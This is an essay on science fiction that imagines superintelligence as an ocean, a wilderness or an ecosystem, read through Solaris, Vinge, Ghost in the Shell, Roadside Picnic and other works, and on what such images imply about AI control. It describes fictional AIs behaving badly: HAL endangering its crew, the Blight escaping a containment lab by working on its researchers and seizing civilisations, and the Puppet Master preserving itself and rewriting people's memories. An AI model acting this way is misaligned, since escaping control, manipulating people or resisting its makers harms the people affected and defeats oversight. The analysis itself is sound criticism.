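# Superintelligence as ocean, wilderness or ecosystem in science fiction, and its effect on public ideas about AI

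## What does it mean to imagine a superintelligence as a place?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. Science fiction writers have imagined machine minds since at least the 1870s, usually as characters, such as a ship's computer with a calm voice or a robot assassin. In a smaller group of stories, the superintelligence is an ocean that covers a planet, a stretch of country where human rules stop applying, or a web of machines that prey on each other and evolve. These are landscape metaphors, images that present AI as a place or natural system.

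Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether it must be artificial, which matters for these stories. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the late 1990s by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an intellect that beats the best human brains by a wide margin in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It leaves open what such a mind would run on. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, an October 2025 announcement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as artificial intelligence that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. An alien sea that thinks could meet Bostrom's definition, though its social skills might be disputed, but not the institute's, because nobody built it. Some of the most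 important stories about minds imagined as places are about minds that fit only the broader definition.

### How a metaphor works

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of a more familiar thing, the source. In "AI is an ocean", the target is AI and the source is the ocean. Anyone who accepts the comparison also accepts conclusions that follow from it, called entailments. For example, the ocean is deep, so most of what happens inside an AI must be hidden. The ocean can drown sailors without malice, so an AI could do terrible harm without malice too. Nobody can command the ocean, so presumably nobody can command AI either.

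Those conclusions could each be true or false of a real AI system, and comparing it to an ocean is no evidence either way. The comparison also leaves out ownership. Nobody owns the high seas, but an AI system usually belongs to a company that trains it, pays for the electricity, sets the price and can switch it off. Someone who thinks of AI only as an ocean leaves that company out, and asking who is responsible starts to sound a bit silly, as it would about a tide.

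*Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Giuliano, 2020) quotes a passage from *The Mill on the Floss* (1860) in which George Eliot makes fun of this effect. Eliot takes up the idea that classics and geometry are ploughs and harrows for the mind, and replies that this settles nothing once one calls the brain an intellectual stomach. "It is astonishing what a different result one gets by changing the metaphor!" Eliot writes, adding that calling a camel the "ship of the desert" is ingenious but not much help in training one. Similarly, an ocean might be a good picture of how an AI feels to the people facing it but a useless guide to managing it.

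The same metaphor can also suggest opposite things. The ocean is a source of food to a fishing fleet, an area to patrol to a navy, and a deadly danger to a bad swimmer. "AI is an ocean" therefore means little until someone emphasizes one aspect of the ocean. Speakers rarely do this in conversation because they have usually moved on by the next sentence, whereas a novelist can develop one aspect over three hundred pages.

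### When the comparison becomes a fact

A story can make a comparison literally true. Chu (2011) builds a theory of science fiction on this idea in *Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?*, a short account of a book of the same name. Chu, a literary scholar at Queens College in New York, argues that the genre turns the figures of speech found in lyric poetry into facts of a story's world. For example, poets personify things, and science fiction makes personification literal in the humanoid robot. Poets also address absent people as if they could hear, and in science fiction telepathy lets those people hear.

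A literalised metaphor is a comparison that a story turns into a fact of its world. Chu's best example concerns a place. In ordinary talk, the claim that globalisation "compresses" distance is abstract. In Karen Tei Yamashita's novel *Tropic of Orange* (1997), the Tropic of Cancer, the actual line of latitude, collides with Los Angeles, disorienting the city. Readers now have to imagine walking through the compressed distance.

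A novelist can make the metaphor "AI is an ocean" literal by writing about a mind that is an ocean. Submarines then have to cope with its depth, and its indifference can mean that people drown. Because the metaphor's implications become events in the plot, readers can test them against each other, which they can't do with a slogan. But what the metaphor leaves out also becomes harder to correct. Someone who calls AI an ocean in conversation can add a moment later that the ocean belongs to a company in California. A novelist can make that correction only by writing an owner into the story, and otherwise readers may never notice that anything is missing.

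Chu argues that such stories, like science fiction in general, represent real things that people can only partly think about, such as globalisation, cyberspace or trauma. Science fiction makes metaphors literal because plain realism can't describe these things adequately. Canavan (2012), in *Review of Seo-Young Chu's Do Metaphors Dream of Literal Sleep?*, admires much of this but objects to the chapter on robot rights, where Chu treats robot stories as being about the moral status of artificial beings. Canavan argues that no such beings exist, that robot stories are allegories of discrimination and exploited labour among humans, and that a critic who says otherwise has mistaken fiction for something real. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, also thinks Chu's argument is weak on robots.

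Canavan argues that robots, aliens and other inscrutable others have only ever been a way to confront the diversity of the human family. This is persuasive for robots, which have faces and do work, so readers can easily tell whom they represent. It is harder to believe of a planet-wide ocean, which has no face, job or grievance that would make it resemble an underpaid worker. If the ocean is an allegory of anything human, it is probably the limits of human understanding. That is quite close to Chu's idea of something real that people can think about only in part.

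### Persons and places

Most famous fictional AIs resemble people in everything but biology. The best known in Germany is the Terminator, the robot assassin of the 1984 film. In a 2019 survey reported in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* (Hermann 2020), 76 percent of respondents knew the name. The others near the top included the android Data from *Star Trek*, the talking car KITT and the droid R2-D2, and none was an ocean.

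In *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the political scientist Hermann (2021) argues that "the desire to tell dramatic stories requires certain types of AI", contrary to the common assumption that writers look at AI and then imagine where it might lead. Films need antagonists, victims and lovers, and an AI can fill these roles very well because the writer can adjust it to the plot. Two storylines dominate as a result. In one, an AI with a body tries to become more human or to pass for human. In the other, a computer system wants to rule humanity. Dramatic need shapes even the design of Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2015). She has a human face and a human actress because the audience, like the young man testing her, has to know that she is a machine and then forget it. On this account, drama requires anthropomorphism, which means giving human traits such as wishes or feelings to something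 that is not human.

Hermann concludes that critics should read fictional AI as drama and metaphor, not as a forecast. HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), can stand for organisations that never admit a fault and blame human error instead. All-powerful systems such as Skynet, the network that runs the war in the Terminator films, represent the helplessness of individuals before much larger structures. Viewers who take these machines literally will worry about robots with intentions and overlook the companies and governments that use ordinary software to score and watch people.

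Heffernan takes this criticism much further and traces the fear of superintelligence itself to a misreading. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that machines would probably take control one day, and pointed to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its people destroy 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve, after arguing for years over whether to spare a laundry mangle. Turing did have a comic novel in mind, but that doesn't show that the worry depends on the novel. An idea that began as a joke can still be right, and this one has to be judged on evidence about machines.

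Hermann's argument is explicitly about popular films, but it mostly applies to minds imagined as places too. Authors who make a greater mind silent and enormous also do so to serve a drama, usually one about the humans facing it. A later overview, *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), describes a scale from plausible futures to social reflection, and a given book may sit anywhere on it. The overview also quotes the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who sent readers in search of predictions to the weather bureau and the Rand Corporation because prediction is not a novelist's business. A thinking ocean in a novel is good evidence of what the image implies, but no evidence of what machines will do.

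Hermann's argument may help explain why minds imagined as places are rarer on screen. An actor can play Ava more easily than a sea, and a sea makes an unsatisfying villain because a villain has to want something and the hero has to be able to win.

Characters in a story can deal with a superintelligence in different ways depending on whether it is imagined as a person or a place. They can plead with a person, trick it, make a deal with it or fight it. The astronaut Dave Bowman can ask HAL to open the pod bay doors and, when it refuses, climb into its memory and disconnect it. The Terminator doesn't bargain, but Sarah Connor can crush it in a hydraulic press, and then the film can end. If the superintelligence is more like a swamp, people can only go in, map it and perhaps put up a fence. Some of them may die there, and the swamp remains afterwards. A swamp also can't be guilty of murder,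 as HAL can, so a reader who wants to blame someone has to look at whoever sent the expedition.

A superintelligence is imagined as a place when the characters treat it as somewhere they are or might go. Its size and physical form don't decide this. HAL has almost no body, and its crew live inside it, while Skynet is a computer network spread over a continent. But both are imagined as persons, because each has a will, an enemy and a way to lose.

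Some fictional AI fits neither description well. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) worked with critics and writers to classify 115 AI systems from the genre. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of their four types is infrastructure, meaning highly connected AI that looks little like a human and does things like manage facilities. Critics can therefore find faceless AI in the genre, but the study can't show how common it is, because the researchers chose their cases partly for variety. Infrastructure is also a tame sort of place, since people install it to do a job.

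### Ocean, wilderness, ecosystem

The landscape metaphors in science fiction come in three main kinds, and the difference between them lies in how each place holds together.

An ocean is undivided. It has no members or factions, and a bucket of it is just water. The standard example is Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), in which a single living sea covers a planet. If a superintelligence is imagined as an ocean, people must face all of it at once or none of it, and they can't negotiate with a more moderate faction.

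A wilderness is territory outside human rule, defined by the border where human laws and habits stop working. Many different things may live inside it, and the territory as a whole may or may not have a mind. Much of the action in stories of this kind takes place near the border.

An ecosystem has many parts that compete with and depend on each other. It has no centre, and it can be formidable even if none of its parts is especially clever. It also changes in a way that people don't expect of an ocean. If people attack an ecosystem this year, next year it may consist of whatever survived.

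One way to tell the ocean, ecosystem and wilderness apart is to imagine removing a piece of each. In an ocean, water fills the gap. In an ecosystem, the loss causes something else to starve or multiply. Removing a piece of wilderness means clearing and policing it, which moves the wilderness's border. Real seas fit all three descriptions, since they contain ecosystems and lie largely outside any country's rule, and novelists are free to mix the categories too. When a book does, it makes sense to classify it by the feature that drives the plot.

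### Three questions for every work

A fair comparison between works this different needs the same questions each time. Three will do:

- Who could control this mind?
- What makes it dangerous?
- What can people still do?

"Control" can mean several things. A captain commands a ship, a shareholder owns part of it, a saboteur can stop it, and a harbour master can only keep it out of port. HAL is supposed to be under the command of the crew and their superiors on Earth, the danger is that it puts the mission ahead of the astronauts' lives, and Bowman can still switch it off. Nobody commands an ordinary sea, which has no mind and kills without intent, but people can chart it, build better boats or stay ashore. The minds that science fiction imagines as places fall somewhere between HAL and the sea. They differ in who commands them, why they are dangerous and what people can do about them, so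 a landscape metaphor doesn't always imply that people are helpless.

Several of the key works are not about AI, so a strict reader could exclude them. The ocean in *Solaris* is alien, and nobody programmed it. In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, the dangerous Zone is what was left behind by visitors from elsewhere, who never appear.

Stories about alien minds belong here because neither Bostrom's definition of superintelligence nor most of what these images imply depends on what the mind is made of. If a mind is too large to take in and shows no interest in talking, the people camped beside it have much the same problem whether it evolved under a strange sun or was built in a laboratory. These books also develop the images most fully and rely least on the familiar talking robot. But their alien minds have no human makers. Nobody trained the ocean of *Solaris*, sold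 access to it or decided to make it bigger, so the alien stories leave out the people who matter most to the question of control.

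## What does fiction imply when a greater mind is an ocean?

When Lem's *Solaris* opens, people have been studying the planet's living ocean for more than a century and have filled a large library with their work. The ocean is black and jelly-like, with no nerves or cells. The planet's orbit first led scientists to suspect that the ocean thinks. Solaris circles two suns, and its orbit should be unstable, but the ocean keeps correcting it.

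Early researchers in solaristics, the science devoted to the ocean, lowered instruments into it, and the ocean rebuilt them. *Revisiting Solaris* (Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode, 2021) collects the novel's accounts of what followed. The altered equipment gave altered readings, the same stimulus never drew the same response twice, and nobody managed to repeat an experiment. Scientists repeat experiments to tell a discovery from an accident, so solaristics lost its main tool almost at once. The literary scholar Istvan Csicsery-Ronay, in *The Book is the Alien* (1985), adds that a researcher whose instrument comes back transformed can't know what it measured.

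The solarists fell back on description. The ocean throws up enormous temporary structures, some bigger than the Grand Canyon, which the scientists gave names such as mimoids (which copy the shapes of nearby things), symmetriads, asymmetriads and extensors. They catalogued about three hundred forms that recur fairly regularly. Kris Kelvin, the psychologist who narrates the book, also says that the ocean rarely repeats itself, and Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode point out that nobody explains how both can be true. The solarists' theories are no better, and Brians, in *Stanislaw Lem*, a study guide to the novel, singles out two, the "autistic ocean" and the "ocean-yogi". He reads all the solarist literature as a parody of academic scholarship that mostly reveals the minds of the scholars.

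The book does not attack science. Kelvin's landing capsule and the station hovering over the waves both work perfectly. The bleakest conclusion in the library, that humans and the ocean can never communicate, comes from a physicist who, Marc Oliver Rieger notes, reaches it by a scientific method.

### The visitors

Shortly before Kelvin arrives, the three men on the station try a cruder approach, bombarding the ocean with X-rays without authorisation. Soon afterwards each wakes to find somebody in the room, apparently drawn from a memory he is ashamed of or can't bear. Gibarian, Kelvin's old teacher, kills himself. The physicist Sartorius locks himself in his laboratory, and the cyberneticist Snaut drinks.

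Kelvin's visitor is Harey, his young wife, who killed herself ten years earlier. (The older English translation, made from the French, calls her Rheya and renames Snaut as Snow.) She doesn't know that she is a copy. Her dress has no fastenings, and she can't stand to be out of Kelvin's sight. Under the microscope her blood looks normal down to the molecules, but below that he finds nothing. In a panic he tricks her into a rocket and fires it into orbit. Another Harey appears, and then there are two identical dresses in his cabin, which frightens him more than anything has yet. The second Harey becomes steadily more human. She works out what she is and tries to kill herself by drinking liquid oxygen, but her body repairs itself.

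The crew suppose that the ocean read the visitors out of their sleeping minds, so for their next message they beam down a recording of Kelvin's waking brain activity, hoping to tell the ocean how much pain the visitors cause. Meanwhile Sartorius and Snaut finish a device that annihilates visitors. Harey, without telling Kelvin, asks them to use it on her. They do, and no visitor comes back.

Something evidently changed, but the book gives no way to tell what. Csicsery-Ronay thinks the disappearance implies that the message "must have 'gone through'". But the characters didn't test the message and the annihilator separately, so the annihilator might have been enough on its own. The ocean might also have finished whatever it was doing.

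Even the link with the X-rays is less certain than the crew assume. Decades earlier, a pilot named Berton who was searching for a lost colleague reported seeing a gigantic child in the waves, moving as if somebody were testing what it could do. A commission concluded that he had hallucinated. If Berton's report was accurate, the ocean was copying people long before anyone irradiated it.

Nobody finds out what the visitors are for. They could be gifts, instruments for examining the crew, or just amplified thoughts. One night a caller with the dead Gibarian's voice tells Kelvin why guessing is hopeless: "Where there are no men, there cannot be motives accessible to men." Snaut doubts that the ocean wants to destroy them, and later wonders whether it is using the visitors to learn about death. A mind could send a lonely man his dead wife either to comfort him or to torture him.

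Nobody in the novel comes close to controlling this mind. The crew can provoke it and eventually destroy what it sends, but they never succeed in making it do a particular thing.

The ocean is dangerous partly because of its size. Earlier in the planet's history, an erupting symmetriad killed more than a hundred people, and some called for a nuclear strike on the ocean, which may not have noticed the people it killed. The danger aboard the station is harder to describe. The crew can't tell whether the ocean is attacking them, so they don't know whether to fight it, apologise to it or thank it.

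The people in *Solaris* can still leave, and the ocean never follows anyone home. Kelvin could go back to Earth at the end, but he decides to stay.

### What Lem said about the ocean

Lem wrote in December 2002, after the premiere of Steven Soderbergh's film version, that he had wanted to "cut all threads leading to the personification" of the ocean. He complained that science fiction had almost always assumed that aliens play a game with us, usually war, whose rules we can eventually learn. An ocean with no face or army would keep contact from following the pattern of two people meeting.

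Lem himself couldn't entirely avoid giving the ocean a temperament. In the same short statement, at least in its English version, the ocean has an ego, is "quite stubborn in his ways", and turns its attention to the "little ants" struggling above its surface. If the ocean's inventor couldn't avoid this, readers probably can't either.

The statement is also weak evidence of what Lem intended when he wrote the book, because the theory came later. In the interview *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts* (1986), he says that he started *Solaris* with no plan to write about failed contact and didn't even know that he would put "some eerie ocean" on the planet.

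Lem thought such a mind was possible. "I believe in a planet-mind," he says in the interview, while defending the speculations of Golem XIV, a superintelligent computer in another of his books. He also lists *Solaris* and *The Invincible*, a later novel about machines that evolved on their own, among the serious works from which he excluded ideas he considered unrealisable.

In his 2002 statement, Lem said that contact with the ocean in *Solaris* "did take place in some strange manner" and that the ocean took voluntary actions, which contradicts many summaries of the novel. He sounded bleaker in a 1987 book of interviews with the critic Stanisław Bereś. There he said that Harey's repeated appearances illustrate an idea close to Kant's thing-in-itself, the reality behind appearances that nobody can reach, and that Kelvin stays on "without any hope whatsoever". The two accounts are compatible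 if the ocean made contact with Kelvin but he never learned what had contacted him.

### Did Kelvin learn anything?

At the end of *Solaris*, Kelvin goes down to the planet's surface and holds out his hand to the ocean. A wave closes around it without touching it. He repeats this until a wave avoids him, as if the ocean had grown bored. He feels changed, and decides to wait for whatever comes next.

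Most critics treat this as a kind of success. In Csicsery-Ronay's summary of the usual reading, Kelvin has finally stopped trying to see himself in the ocean and accepts that it exists apart from him. Csicsery-Ronay finds a contradiction in this. If human beings can perceive only reflections of themselves, Kelvin can't have discovered where the human ends, because he would need an outside view. Critics who admire his new humility have conceded that he learned something from the ocean, which means it wasn't wholly unknowable.

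Patrick Parrinder, the one dissenter Csicsery-Ronay knew of, thinks Kelvin has abandoned humanity for an obsession, as Gulliver does when he becomes infatuated with rational horses. Csicsery-Ronay argues that readers can't settle the matter, because everything they know about the ocean comes from Kelvin.

Slawkowska-Rode and Slawkowski-Rode dispute the standard view on different grounds. They argue that calling the ocean unknowable already puts it in a category and makes it feel a little more manageable than it is. Kelvin does encounter the ocean, they say, but through his body, as fear and dread. They point to scenes in which he feels a gaze on the back of his neck and turns to find an empty room with a black window. On this reading, he begins to change on the way to the station, well before the scene with the wave.

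The reports and theories are the least frightening part of *Solaris*, but Kelvin's feeling of being watched is poor evidence that the ocean is watching him. He has just landed on a wrecked station where one man is dead and another is drunk, and many people in that position would feel watched. Even if the ocean is looking at him, he can't learn what it wants from his dread.

Lin (2025) reads the ocean in *Solaris* as a giant metaphor for the human brain, which Lin calls a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs. On this reading, the visitors resemble people in dreams, who surprise the dreamer even though the dreamer's own brain produces what they say. Lin admits that the resemblance between a rippled sea and a brain is too obvious to prove much, and that the ocean explicitly has no nervous system in the novel. The black box comparison may also be too optimistic, because an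 engineer studying a black box can at least trust the instruments outside it, but the ocean of Solaris rebuilds the instruments used to measure it.

### An ocean that limits minds

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) uses the sea quite differently. Its ocean is the galaxy itself, which has depths, and a mind's depth determines how intelligent it can be. Vinge divides the galaxy into four zones:

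| Zone, from the centre outwards | What can exist there |
|---|---|
| The Unthinking Depths | Nothing as intelligent as a human being |
| The Slow Zone | Human minds and ordinary computers, but no superintelligence and nothing faster than light. Earth is here. |
| The Beyond | Faster-than-light travel, and cleverer machines the higher one goes |
| The Transcend | Superintelligences, which the characters call Powers |

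These limits are laws of nature in the novel, so better engineering can't get around them. A ship's automation gets stupider as the ship sinks from the Beyond towards the Slow Zone, and its faster-than-light drive stops working below the border. The borders also drift, with storms and surges. Vinge expected real superintelligence fairly soon, as he wrote in his 1993 essay on the singularity, and the zones let him write about a distant future in which characters of roughly human intelligence still matter.

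Vinge puts the greatest minds at the top and makes the depths a refuge, whereas sea stories usually put the monster at the bottom. A Power that wants something from the lower zones has to work through agents much less intelligent than itself. Humans come from far down, rather like deep-sea fish, and the low limit on intelligence there also protects them.

The disaster starts when researchers from Straumli Realm, an ambitious young human civilisation, find an archive billions of years old at the bottom edge of the Transcend. They know that studying it is a risk, so they build a laboratory there with an isolated network, which they think will keep them safe. But they have to follow the archive's own instructions to read it, which means building a machine to a design they don't understand. The machine becomes the Blight, an ancient hostile Power, and it is awake for some time before they realise.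 A few of them escape downwards in a ship. Unlike the crew in *Solaris*, they had a containment plan, but it failed because it covered connections to the outside and left the Blight free to work on the people inside.

The Blight takes over whole civilisations in the upper Beyond, using their inhabitants as tools, and it murders another Power. Its goal, at least in outline, is clearly to absorb or control everything within reach.

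The fleeing ship carries the means of controlling the Blight, a countermeasure that also came from the archive and is nearly as strange. Pham Nuwen, a man whose head a dying Power has filled with fragments of its own knowledge, sets it off. The Slow Zone then surges outwards across thousands of light years and swallows the Blight, which can't think there. Commentary on AI usually uses floods to describe a threat to humans, but here the flood overwhelms the superintelligence. It also strands countless innocent civilisations that depended on the technology of the Beyond.

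People in the book can still run to where the enemy is weak, and their courage matters to the plot. But no human could have designed the weapon or fully understands it, and the people who lose their civilisations to it have no say in its use.

### An ocean that produces a mind

In Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), the ocean is where a mind comes from. Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer with an almost entirely artificial body, hunts a hacker known as the Puppet Master, who breaks into people's computerised brains. One victim, a refuse collector, talks fondly about a wife and daughter. The police have to tell him that he lives alone and that the hacker invented his family.

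The hacker turns out to be a program that a branch of the foreign ministry wrote for espionage and for manipulating people. It became aware of itself as it moved around the networks. Its makers treated this as a bug and forced it into a body to cut it off from the net. It calls itself a living, thinking entity born in the sea of information, and it asks for political asylum. When an official objects that it is only a program for preserving itself, it replies that DNA is arguably the same thing.

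The Puppet Master's claim to have been born in a sea implies that it has no manufacturer, and so nobody has a right to own it. The ministry describes the program as stolen property. Both accounts are partly true, because the ministry wrote the code but didn't plan the mind. An earlier scene gives the sea another meaning. Kusanagi goes diving, although her heavy body would sink if her floats failed, and says that as she rises towards the surface she sometimes feels she might become someone else.

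The Puppet Master has decided that it isn't fully alive, because it can copy itself but can't have offspring that differ from it, and a single virus could wipe out a population of identical copies. It proposes merging with Kusanagi. She asks whether she will still be herself afterwards, and it says it can't promise that. They merge moments before the ministry's snipers destroy both bodies. The mind that wakes in a child's body says it is neither of them.

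It is doubtful that the Puppet Master meets the definition of a superintelligence. It is a superb hacker, but the film never shows it far ahead of people at anything else. The three questions still have quite different answers for it than for the ocean in *Solaris*. It has makers, who lose control of it and then settle for trying to kill it. The danger is that it can rewrite a person, first by force, as with the refuse collector, and later by agreement. People can talk to it, ask it awkward questions and hear its terms, but it is less clear how free they are to refuse. Kusanagi is lying in pieces after a fight with a tank when she hears the offer, and she never says yes on screen.

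### Does an ocean mean indifference?

An ocean most readily suggests a mind that is indifferent to people. John Hartridge of the *Oxford Mail* calls the ocean of Solaris "profoundly indifferent to humanity" in a review reproduced on Lem.pl, the site devoted to Stanisław Lem's work.

Indifference and unknowability are separate dangers, and nobody can consistently claim to have found both in the same mind, because calling a mind indifferent means claiming to know that people don't matter to it. An indifferent mind can be lethal, as a ship's propeller is to a fish, but people can learn its habits and keep out of its way. With an unknowable mind, they can't be sure that keeping out of its way helps. Their precautions might provoke it, or it might not notice people at all unless they provoke it.

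The evidence in *Solaris* is mixed on whether the ocean cares about people. It gave no recognisable answer to a century of human greetings, yet the visitors fit their hosts with horrible precision. In Bill Johnston's translation, Kelvin complains that the ocean "had sifted through my entire memory and found its most painful atom". Something that didn't care about people at all would be unlikely to go to that trouble. But mimoids copy whatever is near them, apparently for no reason, and Harey could be the product of the same reflex applied to the strongest trace in a sleeping brain. If so, her creation reflects no attitude at all. Hartridge may be right about the ocean, but nobody in the novel can know.

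The indifferent superintelligences in Vinge's galaxy are the ones people can live with. Most Powers lose interest in the Beyond within a few years, and until then its inhabitants trade with them cautiously. The Blight is a catastrophe because it takes an interest in the Beyond. The Puppet Master also takes an interest in people. It picked out Kusanagi and wants something it can't get alone.

Readers can infer very little about how a greater mind feels towards them from its portrayal as an ocean. The portrayal doesn't remove human responsibility either, although the metaphor alone made that seem likely. In each of these works, identifiable people started the harm or at least made it worse, but the ocean imagery makes them easy to overlook. They include a station crew with an X-ray beam, a laboratory with an archive and a ministry with a spying program.

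In all three works, the greater mind gets inside people. The ocean of Solaris searches its visitors' memories, the Blight operates human beings like tools, and the Puppet Master gives a man false memories of a family before it merges with a policewoman. Three works can't establish a rule, and many fictional minds that have nothing to do with water do the same. Still, the trait suits the ocean image, because water gets in everywhere, and it makes distance a better defence than walls. The ocean finds Harey in Kelvin's memory even though he is inside an armoured station with double plating.

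## What does fiction imply when machine minds are a wilderness?

A wilderness has an edge, unlike the ocean of *Solaris*, so people who live nearby can fence it off. In fiction they usually do, and much of the plot comes from whoever gets past the fence.

The best-known example is the Zone in *Roadside Picnic*. Some years before the main story, the unseen visitors stopped on Earth for about two days and left behind six Zones, each a few square kilometres across, full of lethal traps and objects that nobody can explain. One of them covers part of Harmont, a town in an unnamed English-speaking country. Governments and the United Nations guard the Zones, and an International Institute studies them. Stalkers slip past the guards at night and sell what they bring out. (In *Stalker*, Andrei Tarkovsky's loose film adaptation of 1979, the stalker is a guide who takes clients in, and Russian speakers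 picked up that meaning from the film.)

Some of the finds are useful, such as batteries that never run down. Others are horrible, like the hell slime that dissolves the bones in the legs of Burbridge, an old stalker. The physicist Valentine Pilman compares the way people use these objects to hammering nails with a microscope.

Pilman also explains the title, by comparing the visit to a picnic. Some young people drive into a meadow, light fires, play music all night and leave in the morning. The animals then creep out of hiding and find spark plugs, apple cores and a monkey wrench. If the comparison is right, the Zones are litter, and the visitors may never have noticed that anybody lived here. Pilman discusses other hypotheses, including that the visitors left the objects on purpose as samples for people to study, but readers remember the picnic, perhaps because it is so unflattering.

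Like the Zone, a machine wilderness in fiction tends to be a forbidden territory with a guarded edge and people who make a living by crossing it. The Zone itself is not an AI. Nothing in it clearly has a mind, and whoever made it has gone.

Nobody controls the Zone, although people can carry pieces of it away. It kills without any sign of intent, and the people who buy the pieces are also a danger. The book's protagonist, a stalker named Redrick Schuhart, realises that his clients want hell slime for a weapon, but he lets them have it because his family needs the money.

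The scientists in *Solaris* never managed to repeat an experiment, but a stalker who throws a metal nut ahead and sees it slam into the ground has found a patch of crushing gravity, and can usually expect to find it there next time. Some of what stalkers learn is ugly, such as the fact that someone has to die in a trap called the meatgrinder before the next person can reach the Golden Sphere, which supposedly grants wishes. Redrick brings Burbridge's son Arthur to be that victim without telling him. Arthur dies shouting wishes for a better world. Redrick finds he has no wish of his own, so he repeats Arthur's, and the novel ends before anyone learns whether the sphere works.

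### A broken machine in the middle

John Brunner's *To Conquer Chaos* came out in 1964, eight years before *Roadside Picnic*, and its wilderness does have a machine in it. The Desolation is a wasteland about 150 kilometres across. Monsters come out of it, and people survive in small, scattered villages. Some of these people have visions of an ancient civilisation at the centre of the Desolation. An expedition goes in with a boy who has such visions and finds an organic computer that broke down five hundred years earlier. After the computer is restarted, life on Earth begins to return to normal.

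This is the most optimistic of the wilderness stories about whether people can control machines. Nobody controls the computer for five centuries, but only because nobody knows it exists. The danger comes from a fault. The computer doesn't hate the villagers, and nothing suggests that it is a superintelligence, so once people find it, they can deal with it like any other broken machine.

A fence round the Desolation would have kept some monsters away from some villages, but it would also have kept out the only people who could end the problem. Fencing off a hazard makes sense if nobody can repair it, and Brunner's villagers had no way to know whether theirs could be repaired. The Strugatskys' characters don't know either, and they have much less reason for hope, because if the Zone is litter, it has no off switch.

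### A desert of runaway code

In Hannu Rajaniemi's *The Fractal Prince* (2012), most of the Earth is a wilderness of wildcode, runaway nanotechnology that has merged with living nature. *Wiki/Glossary for The Quantum Thief / The Fractal Prince / Jean le Flambeur* defines wildcode as mindless technology that attacks whatever it meets. The last human city, Sirr, stands at the edge of the desert. According to Kirkus Reviews, its people built it from the habitable fragments of a crashed spaceship.

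The desert contains minds, although wildcode itself may be mindless. *A Puzzle Box of a Quest Fantasy* (Goldschlager, 2012) describes the desert as full of rogue software and bodiless humans, called jinn, looking for bodies to live in. It also holds stored copies of people from before civilisation collapsed. Hunters called mutalibun go in to find these copies and sell them. According to *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Hannu Rajaniemi* (Wolfe, 2012), such copies, known as gogols, are essentially uploaded minds used as slaves.

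The mutalibun do roughly what stalkers do, except that they trade in people. Rajaniemi told Jewell, in *Author Interview*, that he had a different trade in mind, grave-robbing. He said that ancient Cairo and Baghdad stood on the ruins of older civilisations and that grave-robbing was a proper profession there, with published manuals on avoiding the traps in the pyramids.

The desert also protects the city. Most of the superintelligences in this novel belong to the Sobornost, a collective of uploaded minds that rules the inner solar system and wants to upload everybody else. The Sobornost once tried to upload everyone on Earth, but the wildcode stopped it. Laz (2013) says in *The Fractal Prince*, a review of the novel, that the wildcode is the only thing that saves the people of Sirr. A treaty now obliges the Sobornost to buy minds through the mutalibun. The city's council is about to vote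 on whether to relax the treaty so that Sobornost machines can harvest the desert themselves.

The people of Sirr can't command the wildcode, but protective devices called Seals let them live beside it. The ruling Gomelez family makes the Seals with knowledge an ancestor got from the Aun, strange beings with power over the wildcode, in exchange for worship and a chance to see the world through human eyes. The protection is imperfect. Wolfe picks out a moving scene in which Tawaddud, a daughter of the ruling house, shows a rich merchant the poor districts and her work there healing wildcode infections. A wilderness that keeps out a stronger enemy is worth having, though the people it infects may disagree with the family that makes the Seals about this.

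### When humans are the wildlife

In Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet" (1969), humans have less freedom than Pilman's animals, which can wander about the meadow. Intelligent machines occupy a futuristic Manhattan and keep the 19,940 remaining humans on a reserve. They find people primitive and rather dull, and mostly ignore them unless one strays into machine territory.

An author named Anderson strays on purpose, though he knows that escape is futile and that the machines won't understand the gesture. A robot called Euler catches him, but Euler's superior, Dominant, first wants to question him about his latest story, in which settlers on a harsh planet revert to a Neanderthal way of life. The machines demand to know what it means. Anderson insists that it is only a fantasy, then gives in and suggests that a society may be unable to advance while something primitive holds it back.

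Within a week the machines are gone. Anderson's wife congratulates him on tricking them, but he thinks he told them the truth. They spoke English, had humanlike bodies and used personal names, all left over from their history with people. Without humans around, they can turn into something people cannot understand.

In Aldiss's story, the machines control the humans, and they are dangerous mainly because they can lock up a whole species without much thought. A person can respond by telling a story, which works because the machines are still humanlike enough to interview an author and worry about what he meant. Nobody could try this on the Zone, or on these same machines a month later. Aldiss has the machines begin as persons and become more like a wilderness as they leave, which is lucky for the people on the reserve, but those people have no say in where the machines go next.

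### Robots that leave by agreement

Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) has the only peaceful border of the five. On a moon called Panga, factory robots became conscious and stopped working. Humans and robots negotiated a settlement, the Parting Promise, and the robots went to live in the wilderness. According to a review in the online magazine Strange Horizons, the settlement lets robots return if and how they choose, but humans may not initiate contact.

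The humans withdrew as well, giving up automated factories for farms and small communities. They have since lived only in one city and its satellite villages, according to BookPage's review of *A Psalm for the Wild-Built*. About two hundred years later, a restless monk named Dex travels into the wild to look for an abandoned monastery and meets Mosscap, a robot that other robots built from the parts of older ones. Mosscap has volunteered to find out what humans need. The two mostly talk, and Mosscap tells Dex that living things don't have to justify their existence by being useful.

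Nobody controls the robots, because the humans promised not to try. The main danger was the old industrial economy, which was wrecking the moon before the robots walked out. People can keep their promise and make tea.

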